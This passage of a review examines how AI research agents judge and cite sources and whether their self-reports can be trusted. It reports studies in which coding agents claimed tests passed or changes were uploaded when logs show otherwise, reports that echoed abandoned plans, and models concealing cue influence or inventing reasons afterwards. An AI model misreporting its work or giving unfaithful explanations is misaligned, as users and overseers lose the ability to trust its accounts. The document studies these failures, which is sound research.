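*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented facts, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each test showed the model two tables about a fictional person, building or product that differed in one entry, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose the correct one. It answered first with no sources named, then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. The researchers measured how much the source labels changed the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

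All 13 open models, from four families, gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although the tables gave them no way to determine the answer.

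Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same table appeared twice, under the names of two social media users, every model favoured it over the government's table. The same happened when both copies carried one user's name, even though no second person had vouched for the fact. But when a single copy carried both users' names, the models still favoured the government's table. They were therefore responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed, although on Goldman's account a copy should add no weight.

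Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Research agents may well face this problem on the open web, where dozens of sites can copy one press release.

Earlier work had suggested that signs of credibility have little influence on models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of real web passages that disagreed, for example about whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding a line that said a passage was about the user's question made the models give the answer it supported substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or even made them give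 that answer less often. But the prompts didn't include the passages' web addresses, so the experiment didn't test whether a publisher's name matters.

Newer models can usually tell which source is more reliable, but they don't always accept that source's claim. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim it would accept. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

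When a question has only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss. A model that followed the source with the better track record would therefore change its choice every time the records were swapped, a shift of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
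| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

An agent could therefore correctly tell a user that one source is more reliable and still base its conclusion on the other. Developers may be able to change this through the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was 1 point with the original text, 26 points when the researchers restated the facts about the sources, and 64 points when they also organized those facts and added a rule for weighing evidence.

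The same model handled copied evidence fairly well. Adding a second speaker who passed on the first speaker's report moved the model's choices by only 6 points, while replacing that copy with a separate observation moved them by 59. But these scenarios stated where every report came from, which web pages often don't do.

### Familiar names

Models may have learned the reputations of real publishers in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, the model chose between articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to favour any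 outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

Those models chose from articles that the researchers supplied. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. To compare sites fairly, they paired results that met the same requirements in the user's request and showed each result in every position on the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, most favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

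The researchers then paired results where one met an extra requirement. They counted the cases in which an agent selected only one of the two:

| Site offering the worse result | Site offering the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

The sites might differ in other ways, so Song and colleagues also swapped the site names and addresses while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. Depending on the model, agents were 9 to 21 points more likely to choose a scholarly paper under a favoured site's name than under an avoided one's. For products, the difference was 19 to 65 points.

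The company names on a page can matter more than the publisher's name. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave small OpenAI and Google models fixed descriptions of five products and asked for a ranking. Revealing the brand names changed the ranking two to three times as much as repeating the same prompt did, while revealing the publishers' names had a much smaller effect. In another test, the prompt stated that the brand names had been assigned at random. OpenAI's model still put the same product description in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. A comparison of heat pumps could therefore depend partly on what the model had already learned about each manufacturer, even if it cited only independent tests.

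These beliefs may also affect what an agent finds. When the OpenAI model would have recommended a brand without searching, it named that brand in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. A user could notice this if the log showed the queries.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that earlier audits found ordinary search engines also take most of their news from a small number of popular outlets. But a search engine at least shows the user the other results.

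### When several sources agree

If two pages support the same fact, an agent can cite either without making a mistake. *CITECHOICE* tested what determines which one it cites. Its GPT-5.4 agent researched 129 everyday questions, and the researchers found 113 pairs of pages in its search results that supported the same fact. They replayed each run, changing only the order of the two pages or the presentation of one of them, and had the model write the final answer again. A human reviewer later confirmed that 103 of the pairs supported the same fact.

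In the test of presentation, a language model rewrote one page in each pair twice with the same facts, once as continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or tables. The prose version received roughly 2.7 citations per answer, and the structured version received 0.50 more. The other page in the pair lost almost no citations.

Structure didn't clearly affect whether the agent cited the page at all. The estimated increase was 4.5 points, but the margin of error ran from a decrease of 1.4 to an increase of 10.4. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, so layout may not be the only cause. Formatting could still mislead a user who counts links to judge how heavily a report relies on a page.

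The order of search results affected the agent's citations less than the raw citation rates suggest. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that came first in its search results and 42.8% of those that came fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. But search engines are designed to put the most useful pages first. When the researchers moved a page above its matched rival, it became only 7.9 points more likely to be cited, and in a separate test with 56 other pairs the difference was zero. These figures come from different groups of pages, so they can't show exactly how much of the gap is due to order, but they suggest that most of it comes from differences between the pages themselves.

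Other experiments gave conflicting results on both order and formatting. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), who work at the software company Sprinklr, gave six models two versions of a product review at a time, with invented brand names, and recorded which one they cited first. They found that the models nearly always cited the first-listed review first and that formatting hardly mattered. Chen and Koudas used eight real sources. OpenAI's small model cited a source in 60% of its answers when it was listed first and 43% when it was listed last, but the order made no difference to Google's model.

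The number of citations may explain part of the disagreement. In the two-review test, 86% of answers linked to only one page, so even a slight preference could decide which one. The *CITECHOICE* agent typically cited six pages per answer, so it could easily include both pages in a pair.

### How much changes from one run to the next

Some citation choices are partly random. When *CITECHOICE* regenerated 120 answers from exactly the same research, the agent changed its decision about whether to cite the page being tested in 15% of cases. This could happen if 30% of the decisions were coin tosses, which differ half the time when repeated, and the rest were fixed. It could also happen if the agent made its usual choice about 92% of the time on every decision. The user can't tell from one report which omissions were close calls.

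The sources vary much more when the agent also searches again. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of pages both cite by the number of distinct pages cited in either. If two reports cite ten pages each and five of those pages appear in both, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

*Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a commercial research agent the same prompt ten times. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) ran two agents 18 times each on nearly identical prompts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) repeated questions on AI search products and compared the websites they cited rather than the individual pages. The table includes these results and one from Chen and Koudas.

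| System | What was compared | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial research agent | Pages | 1% |
| Agent using Claude Sonnet 5 | Pages | 5% |
| Search with GPT-5.4 nano | Pages | 15% |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Terra | Pages | 44% |
| Gemini | Websites | 30% |
| SearchGPT | Websites | 40% |
| Perplexity | Websites | 50% |

A specialized research tool may cite sources more consistently on some questions. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) collected reports from a tool for finding academic papers and later repeated the queries. Depending on the query, between 34% and 95% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second.

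Agents are somewhat more consistent in what they write about than in which pages they cite. The commercial agent's reports overlapped by about 12% in the organizations and other names they mentioned, compared with 1% in the pages they cited. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that repeated runs often retrieve different pages from the same websites, which would make website overlap higher than page overlap.

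A user who only wants to check whether a report's claims are supported can read the cited passages and ignore this variation. But the variation matters a great deal if she wants to know why the Finnish trial is missing. The agent may have judged the trial unreliable, or it may have left the trial out by chance and would cite it next time.

A user can run the request again to see whether chance affected the report. If the two reports reach different conclusions, at least one conclusion depends on chance. If they agree while citing different pages, she can be a little more confident, but the reports aren't independent, because both come from the same model, with the same preferences, and may draw on the same websites. A relevant page that the agent opens in every run but never cites is worth a closer look, because chance is unlikely to explain the omission.

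### Criteria the user didn't choose

An agent also needs some standard for deciding what its evidence shows. Sharma and Suchdev asked their two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. They asked for special attention to long-term growth in a third of the prompts and to resilience in another third, and stated no priority in the rest. They didn't specify how to measure growth or resilience in any of the prompts, and neither agent asked.

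Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. When the priority was growth, the two agents reached opposite conclusions. Four of the OpenAI agent's six reports ranked the companies on growth, and all four put Microsoft ahead after accounting for risk or predictability. Two of the Anthropic agent's reports ranked them on growth, and both put Alphabet ahead because it was growing faster. When the priority was resilience, every report that ranked the companies on it chose Microsoft, but the agents gave partly different reasons. The OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising downturns, and the Anthropic agent cited its credit rating.

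The agents also relied on very different evidence. OpenAI's agent cited 21 different sources across its 18 runs, and 94% of its citations were to nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. Anthropic's agent cited 391 different sources. Filings are a good source for past revenue, but they may be less reliable about a company's prospects because the company has an interest in how readers see them.

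The study covers one comparison and only six runs per agent for each prompt, so the preferences might not hold for other questions. It still shows that two reports can follow the same request and disagree without either misquoting a source. Similarly, if the heat pump user asked for the "most economical" system, one agent might choose the system with the lowest average bill, while another might choose the one least affected by a rise in electricity prices.

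### Which preferences are defensible?

A source's name is useful evidence when the agent can't check the claim directly. If the agent knows nothing else, it is reasonable to believe a regulator over an anonymous user about electricity tariffs. But Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They think institutions generally deserve trust, but note that lobbyists can capture them and that people with little power may know things that institutions overlook. For example, a homeowner may be a better source than a regulator on how loud a heat pump is at night.

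A good preference should depend on the subject, and some do. When Khan and colleagues asked models to choose papers for a seminar, different models might rank journals differently, but their choices generally followed the topic. They chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. Models often treated a news outlet's age differently depending on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date.

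Relying on a name is harder to justify when it replaces information the agent could look up. Song and colleagues noticed agents choosing a product with no listed price because the shop was usually cheap. When they listed the same price for both products, all five models they tested favoured the preferred shop less, by 3 to 28 points, but most of the preference remained.

Training can produce this kind of shortcut. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products and attached an invented shop's name to the better one 80% of the time. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked that shop 70 to 75% of the time.

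Some preferences also reward publishers for the wrong things. In the test by Vishwakarma and colleagues, all six models strongly favoured a review dated 2026 over an otherwise matching one dated 2019. Recency matters for electricity prices but much less for the physics of heat pumps, and a publisher can change a date without updating the page. Most of the models also favoured confident wording over hedged wording, which is hard to defend because a careful author's use of "might" may be the only sign that a saving depends on good insulation.

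The Microsoft and Alphabet reports use different criteria because an investor could reasonably care about either fast or steady growth. The agents chose these criteria, but the user should have made that choice. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that agents let users revise the proposed criteria before the research begins.

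## Can an agent's reliability judgments be stated in a form a user can check?

Researchers can infer which source an agent trusts more by swapping the names on two pages, but ordinary users can't run such experiments. They need the agent to state its reliability judgments in a form that lets them notice when those judgments are wrong. The most explicit form is a probability for each source and a rule for combining the probabilities.

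### A rule for combining sources

Suppose the homeowner asks whether a certain heat pump would lower her bills, and every source answers yes or no. The odds of yes are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so a user with no opinion starts at 1. A source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of its answer by r/(1 − r), which is the source's weight in Goldman's sense.

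Suppose one source with r = 0.9 says yes and three sources with r = 0.7 say no. The first multiplies the odds of yes by 9. Each of the other three divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so together they divide the odds by about 12.7. The odds end up at 0.71, which is a probability of about 41%.

The rule assumes that the sources err independently. If the three sources copied one another, they should count as one, so the odds are 9/2.33, or 3.86, and the probability of yes is about 79%. The answer changes from "probably not" to "probably", although every source's score stays the same. A user who saw only the scores could not tell which answer was right.

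Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because the sources seldom make the same mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, therefore multiply each source's weight by the number of possible wrong answers, assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. With ten possible wrong answers, a source that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 23 instead of 2.3.

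### Estimating reliability and facts together

Nobody knows r for most websites. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the sources' reliability and the facts at the same time. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava published an early version in 2009. In its simplest form, the method repeats a short loop:

1. Give every source the same reliability, such as 80%.
2. Use the sources' weights to calculate how probable each answer is.
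3. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of its answers.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the numbers settle.

The loop fails when most sources share an error. Suppose five websites answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. Two sites get everything right, while the other three get seven right and make the same three mistakes. In the first round, three sites outvote two on each mistaken answer, so the loop gives it an 80% probability of being correct. The loop then raises its reliability estimate for the three less accurate sites to 94% and lowers its estimate for the two accurate ones to 76%. In the second round, the probability assigned to each mistaken answer rises to 99.7%.

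Dong and colleagues therefore start looking for copying in the first round. Their main clue is shared errors. For example, if two sites are each right 70% of the time on questions with ten possible wrong answers, and a copier would copy 80% of its entries, then giving the same wrong answer multiplies the odds that one site copied the other by 27, while giving the same correct answer multiplies them by only 1.3. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds that a site has probably copied part of its data if that part is much more or less accurate than the rest.

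One test used data from 877 online bookstores to identify who wrote computer-science books, and the researchers checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A plain vote among the stores was right for 71 books, and weighting the stores by accuracy raised that to 79. Discounting information that stores had copied from each other, without weighting by accuracy, got 83 right, and doing both got 87. A vote among only the ten most-copied stores got 58 right, so a source that many others repeat isn't necessarily a good one.

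Copy detection has limits too. It needs to recognize some of the shared errors as errors, which is hard if nearly every source repeats them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that several sites may also copy from a common source or through a chain of others. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) points out that sources can be correlated without any copying. For example, ten heat pump sites might each do their own arithmetic but start from the same laboratory figure.

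Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied truth discovery to the web as a whole in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, that software had extracted from more than two billion pages. These were enough to score 119 million pages. Their model separates a page's own errors from the software's extraction errors, which earlier work had found to be far more common. An agent needs to make the same distinction so that a correct page doesn't lose credibility when the agent misreads it.

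The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers examined 100 sites with very high trust scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank.

The researchers roughly halved the error in the method's estimates of which facts were true by setting its starting values from Freebase, a database of known facts. A trusted starting point can therefore keep the method from accepting a false claim because most sources make it, but someone has to choose that starting point. The researchers left out copy detection because nobody had made it work for billions of sources. An agent comparing forty pages would have the opposite problem, since two pages on heat pumps may share too few claims to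 reveal copying.

### Search systems that use reliability

Several newer systems apply these ideas to retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes one called RA-RAG. It answers a set of test questions from each source separately, then runs a loop like the one above to estimate each source's reliability. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG consults the most reliable sources that have relevant information and takes a weighted vote.

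In one example, the question was when a television series would return. Two sources said November 2018 and one said November 2017. A simple majority vote chose 2018, but RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the 2017 source at 0.89, so it correctly chose 2017. RA-RAG also performed well when more than half of nine artificial sources were mostly false, probably because those sources didn't always give the same false answer.

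The researchers then tried the method on two politicians and a social media account, using Google News to check their claims:

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Social media account | 0.660 | 0.738 |

These estimates are close, but the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and the news results may have included reports of its verdicts. PolitiFact also selects claims that seem to need checking, so Politician A may be right much more than 16.5% of the time overall. The researchers say the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, which have few other sources to compare.

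A simpler approach gives every type of source a fixed score. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's relevance to the question by a score for its type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages and 0.50 for blogs. A blog post with a relevance of 0.9 would get 0.45 and rank below a government page with a relevance of 0.6, which would get 0.54. A user can easily check this rule and see what is wrong with it if the blogger measured real houses and the government page didn't.

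In a test with ten health questions and 120 documents, the rule raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But the share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a source's type is a weak defence against misinformation.

Other systems base their scores on feedback from people. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) spreads feedback on some documents to related ones. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises or lowers a source's score according to users' feedback on the answers. It separately scores whether the model used the source, because the model sometimes answered without using its documents.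 Feedback helps only if users can tell when an answer is right, and the homeowner may not know whether hers was right until her next winter bill.

Tests of such systems can also make the rating problem look easier than it is. *ReliableRAG* (2026) plants three documents that support the same wrong answer. In one version of the test, the researchers give the planted documents a credibility of 1 and the Wikipedia documents a 10, to measure how well the system could do with ideal ratings. In the other, a model has to rate the documents itself, as a research agent would.

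### How far site ratings agree

An agent could also use published ratings. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* score more than 35,000 news sources from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. The company lists AI providers among its users. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, researchers treat sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

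*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. The raters mostly agreed on which sites were better, but their scores for individual sites could differ greatly. The table shows some of these scores on a common scale from 0 to 1.

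| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Group of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

An agent that rejected every site rated below 0.60 would accept the Chicago Tribune under three of these ratings and reject it under the fourth. It would accept Fox News under only one. Overall, 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60, compared with 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated, though partly because they rated different sites.

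Raters, like sources, may agree because they share a bias. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) argues that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings reflect familiar political assumptions instead of measured accuracy. One man owns the site and makes all the final decisions, and the site carries a warning that its method isn't scientifically tested. The paper found the site in 372 research papers, none of which adequately described it as one person's opinion or justified using it despite its flaws. Some papers use the ratings to train or test software that detects misinformation, so the software may learn these opinions as facts.

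The site's credibility score also combines accuracy with other qualities, so it can mislead a user who wants to know which of two sites makes fewer errors. It awards up to four points for factual reporting and three for political balance, plus points for traffic and age. A new, little-read site with a clear political leaning and the highest factual rating would get 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 points, or "medium credibility". A popular centrist site with a lower factual rating would get at least 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, or "high credibility".

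Language models largely agree with experts about which news sites are unreliable. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the homepages of 2,286 news sites. The models identified 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, rated about a third of these unreliable.

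Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often appear together in training data. The comparison takes NewsGuard's ratings as correct, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from NewsGuard. The models are one or two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

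The models did nearly as well with only a site's web address as with its homepage. On a measure that combines missed sites and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. So if an agent explains its rating by describing a site's careful sourcing, the user can't assume that it examined the sourcing.

### A score for a site or reasons about a claim

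A site's score is an average over everything it publishes. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reprint accurate articles from news agencies, while good newspapers sometimes publish slanted ones. Outside the news, a heat pump manufacturer is similarly an excellent source for the size of its product but a doubtful one for how much money the product will save. Ratings of news sites also don't cover most of the manufacturers, trade bodies and research institutes that the homeowner's agent would cite.

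A single number also combines different faults. *SmartMTD* (2017), a truth-discovery method, separates sources that state falsehoods from sources that leave out truths. The manufacturer's brochure might contain no false figures but omit how the pump performs in severe cold. If the brochure had a low score, the homeowner couldn't tell from it whether to distrust the brochure's figures or look for missing ones.

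A source's reliability can be judged with one overall score or with separate ratings for different qualities. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, has a model give each cited website one score from 1 to 10 and then averages the scores. The research agent in *VeriTrace* (2026) gives each page separate ratings from 1 to 5 for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, following written definitions. For example, a primary source or peer-reviewed page gets 5 for authority. A user could disagree with one rating and accept the rest, but she would still have to ask why a page got a 3 for accuracy.

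Stating the facts behind the judgment would give her more to check. For an imaginary trial, the agent might provide these:

| Reason | What the agent could state | What the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A public research institute ran the trial | Who runs the institute and what else it has published |
| Date | It measured bills in 2022 and 2023 | Whether energy prices have changed since then |
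| Method | It metered 80 houses, mostly well insulated | Whether her house is like them |
| Interest | A manufacturer paid half the cost | The trial's funding statement |
| Corroboration | A second trial in other houses found similar savings | Whether the two trials really used separate data |

If the agent explains a reliability judgment by giving facts about the source, the user may be able to discover an error in them within a few minutes, whereas she could never show that "reliability: 8 out of 10" was wrong. She can also apply her own standards to the facts. However, they take longer to read than a number, and they don't prove that the agent based its judgment on them.

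An agent could give reasons only for the few sources that its conclusion depends on, and say what would change that conclusion. In the example with four sources, the most useful sentence would be "The answer depends on whether the three negative reports are independent." The user could then check whether the reports came from the same press release, without knowing any probability theory.

### Three objections

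The first objection is that precise numbers mislead. RA-RAG's reliability estimates for its three real sources were off by 1 to 8 percentage points, and even errors this small can change the result substantially. In the four-source example, with the three negative sources independent, the probability of yes is 41% when the positive source's reliability is 0.90. It falls to 26% if that reliability is 0.82 and rises to 79% if it is 0.98. An agent that reported "41%" would be claiming to know much more than it did.

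Some published scores are converted from verbal descriptions. For one of the lists in its pooled ratings, Science Feedback had an analyst read a French magazine's descriptions of newspapers and turn them into numbers. Categories such as "high" and "low" depend on cut-offs that may be just as arbitrary as such numbers, even though they look less exact. The agent would be more honest if it tried a range of plausible values and reported whether its conclusion stays the same.

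Critics also worry about the power of whoever does the rating. A publisher could lose its readers because of a low score, and the public may be unable to inspect the scores. NewsGuard, for example, let Lin and colleagues publish only five of its ratings. But a developer who doesn't publish ratings has the same power, because the agent still has to prefer some sources to others. Restricting the agent to a curated collection doesn't remove this power either. It also leaves some questions without sources, as *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes.

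Pooling ratings can reduce any one rater's influence. Science Feedback combines lists from many raters in its *Consensus Credibility Scores* and publishes the conditions for inclusion, such as a commitment to non-partisanship. Pooling doesn't remove biases the raters share. A better safeguard is to let the user see which ratings the agent used and replace them with others. Disclosing the ratings also gives a publisher something specific to dispute.

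Publishers may also game published criteria, much as charities cut their overheads to improve their Charity Navigator ratings. Publishers pay attention to ratings. Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, told its readers that it had earned NewsGuard points for promptly correcting errors. If other newsrooms correct errors to earn the same points, readers benefit. But a site can also add an invented author, a recent date or a list of references it never used.

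Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a simple form of cheating by giving misleading documents the labels of more reliable types of source. Their system was worse at keeping these documents out. Even a score based on accuracy can be abused. When Google's researchers checked 100 sites with high trust scores, 12 had too few nontrivial facts. One Hindi film site, for example, stated that its films were in Hindi. A dishonest site could publish thousands of obvious facts to raise its score, so that readers would trust one false claim it profits from.

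Keeping the criteria secret would make them harder to game, but it would also prevent users from checking the judgments. Developers could instead rely on evidence that publishers don't control. Nieman Lab describes research that treats a politically diverse audience as a sign of a news site's quality. For a claim about heat pumps, the best such evidence is a separate measurement by someone with nothing to sell. A publisher can write "independently tested" on its own page much more easily than it can get an independent laboratory to publish the same result.

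## Can a user rely on the agent's own account of its choices?

Suppose the heat pump report ends with a note: "I read the Finnish field trial but left it out because the homes were poorly insulated." The homeowner can open the trial and check the insulation. She will find it harder to check whether the agent read the trial, and harder still to check whether the agent left it out because of the insulation. The note is useful evidence only if such accounts usually match what happened.

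### What coding agents do and what they report

The most direct comparison of agents' self-reports with their logs covers coding agents, not agents that search the web. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used these agents on their own projects. It compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions (355,942 in all), and its final message telling the developer what it had done.

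On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

Much of this is ordinary brevity, since a message that covered every action would be as long as the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message contained four claims. The researchers also matched each claim to at most one action, so "I checked the configuration files" counted as one action even if the agent had opened twenty files.

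Claims about actions the agent never took are more worrying. One agent wrote that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another wrote that it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no upload. A research agent could write that it had "reviewed the evidence on cold climates" after seeing only a page of search snippets.

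Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether the messages describe the plan instead of the work. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated the share of the message's sequence that appears in the plan, in the same order, and subtracted the share that appears in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. If its message mentions all three steps, the plan contains 3/3 of the message and the log contains 2/3, so the result is +1/3.

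The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so the messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, the messages did resemble the abandoned plan more than the work.

The measure produces part of this trend. If the log contains every planned step in order, the message can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the result can't be above zero. The measure is also coarse, because each message has only about four claims. The finding still matters for research agents, because some products ask the user to approve a plan before the run. If the agent then departs from the plan but its account still matches it, the user will think the agent did what she approved.

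### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

To test a stated reason, researchers have to change something and see whether the model's answer changes. Before answering, many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat this text as an explanation without further tests. They ask whether each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the steps include every important cause, and the reasoning is sound. For example, the note about the Finnish trial would be incomplete if the agent had also passed over the trial because it came from an unfamiliar website.

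A common experiment is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In older results that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that such tests can make models' explanations seem less reliable than they are.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), models facing moral choices mostly mentioned the information that had swayed them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work in which models tended to reason more faithfully when they needed the reasoning to solve the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than other models but "far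 from perfect". A model may not need much reasoning to prefer one familiar website to another, so its account of that choice could be less faithful.

Most of what influences a research agent reaches it through its tools, not through the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested whether the route affects what the model discloses. The researchers asked 15 open models about contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's own views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in a tool result. Among answers that followed the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to do so.

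All 15 models disclosed the influence of the user's views less often when signs of those views came through a tool than when they came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed the influence less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they received a summary. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool in only seven of them. The texts in these tests described the user, so models may treat evidence from web pages differently.

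Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards may work even less well. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three open models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, for either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name). The models included the obvious choice more than 99% of the time without the insertion, and between 7% and 44% of the time with it.

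The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" The table shows how often each model gave the inserted reason.

| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

Otherwise, the models invented explanations, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists. So the reasoning text strongly affected the answers, but the models usually left it out of their later explanations. The researchers appear to have asked the question even when a model had kept the obvious choice, which would make the percentages too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Still, the homeowner would ask much the same question about the missing Finnish trial, and a sensible answer would be weak evidence of the real reason.

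Hao and colleagues excluded closed models because their full reasoning isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't run this test on most commercial research agents.

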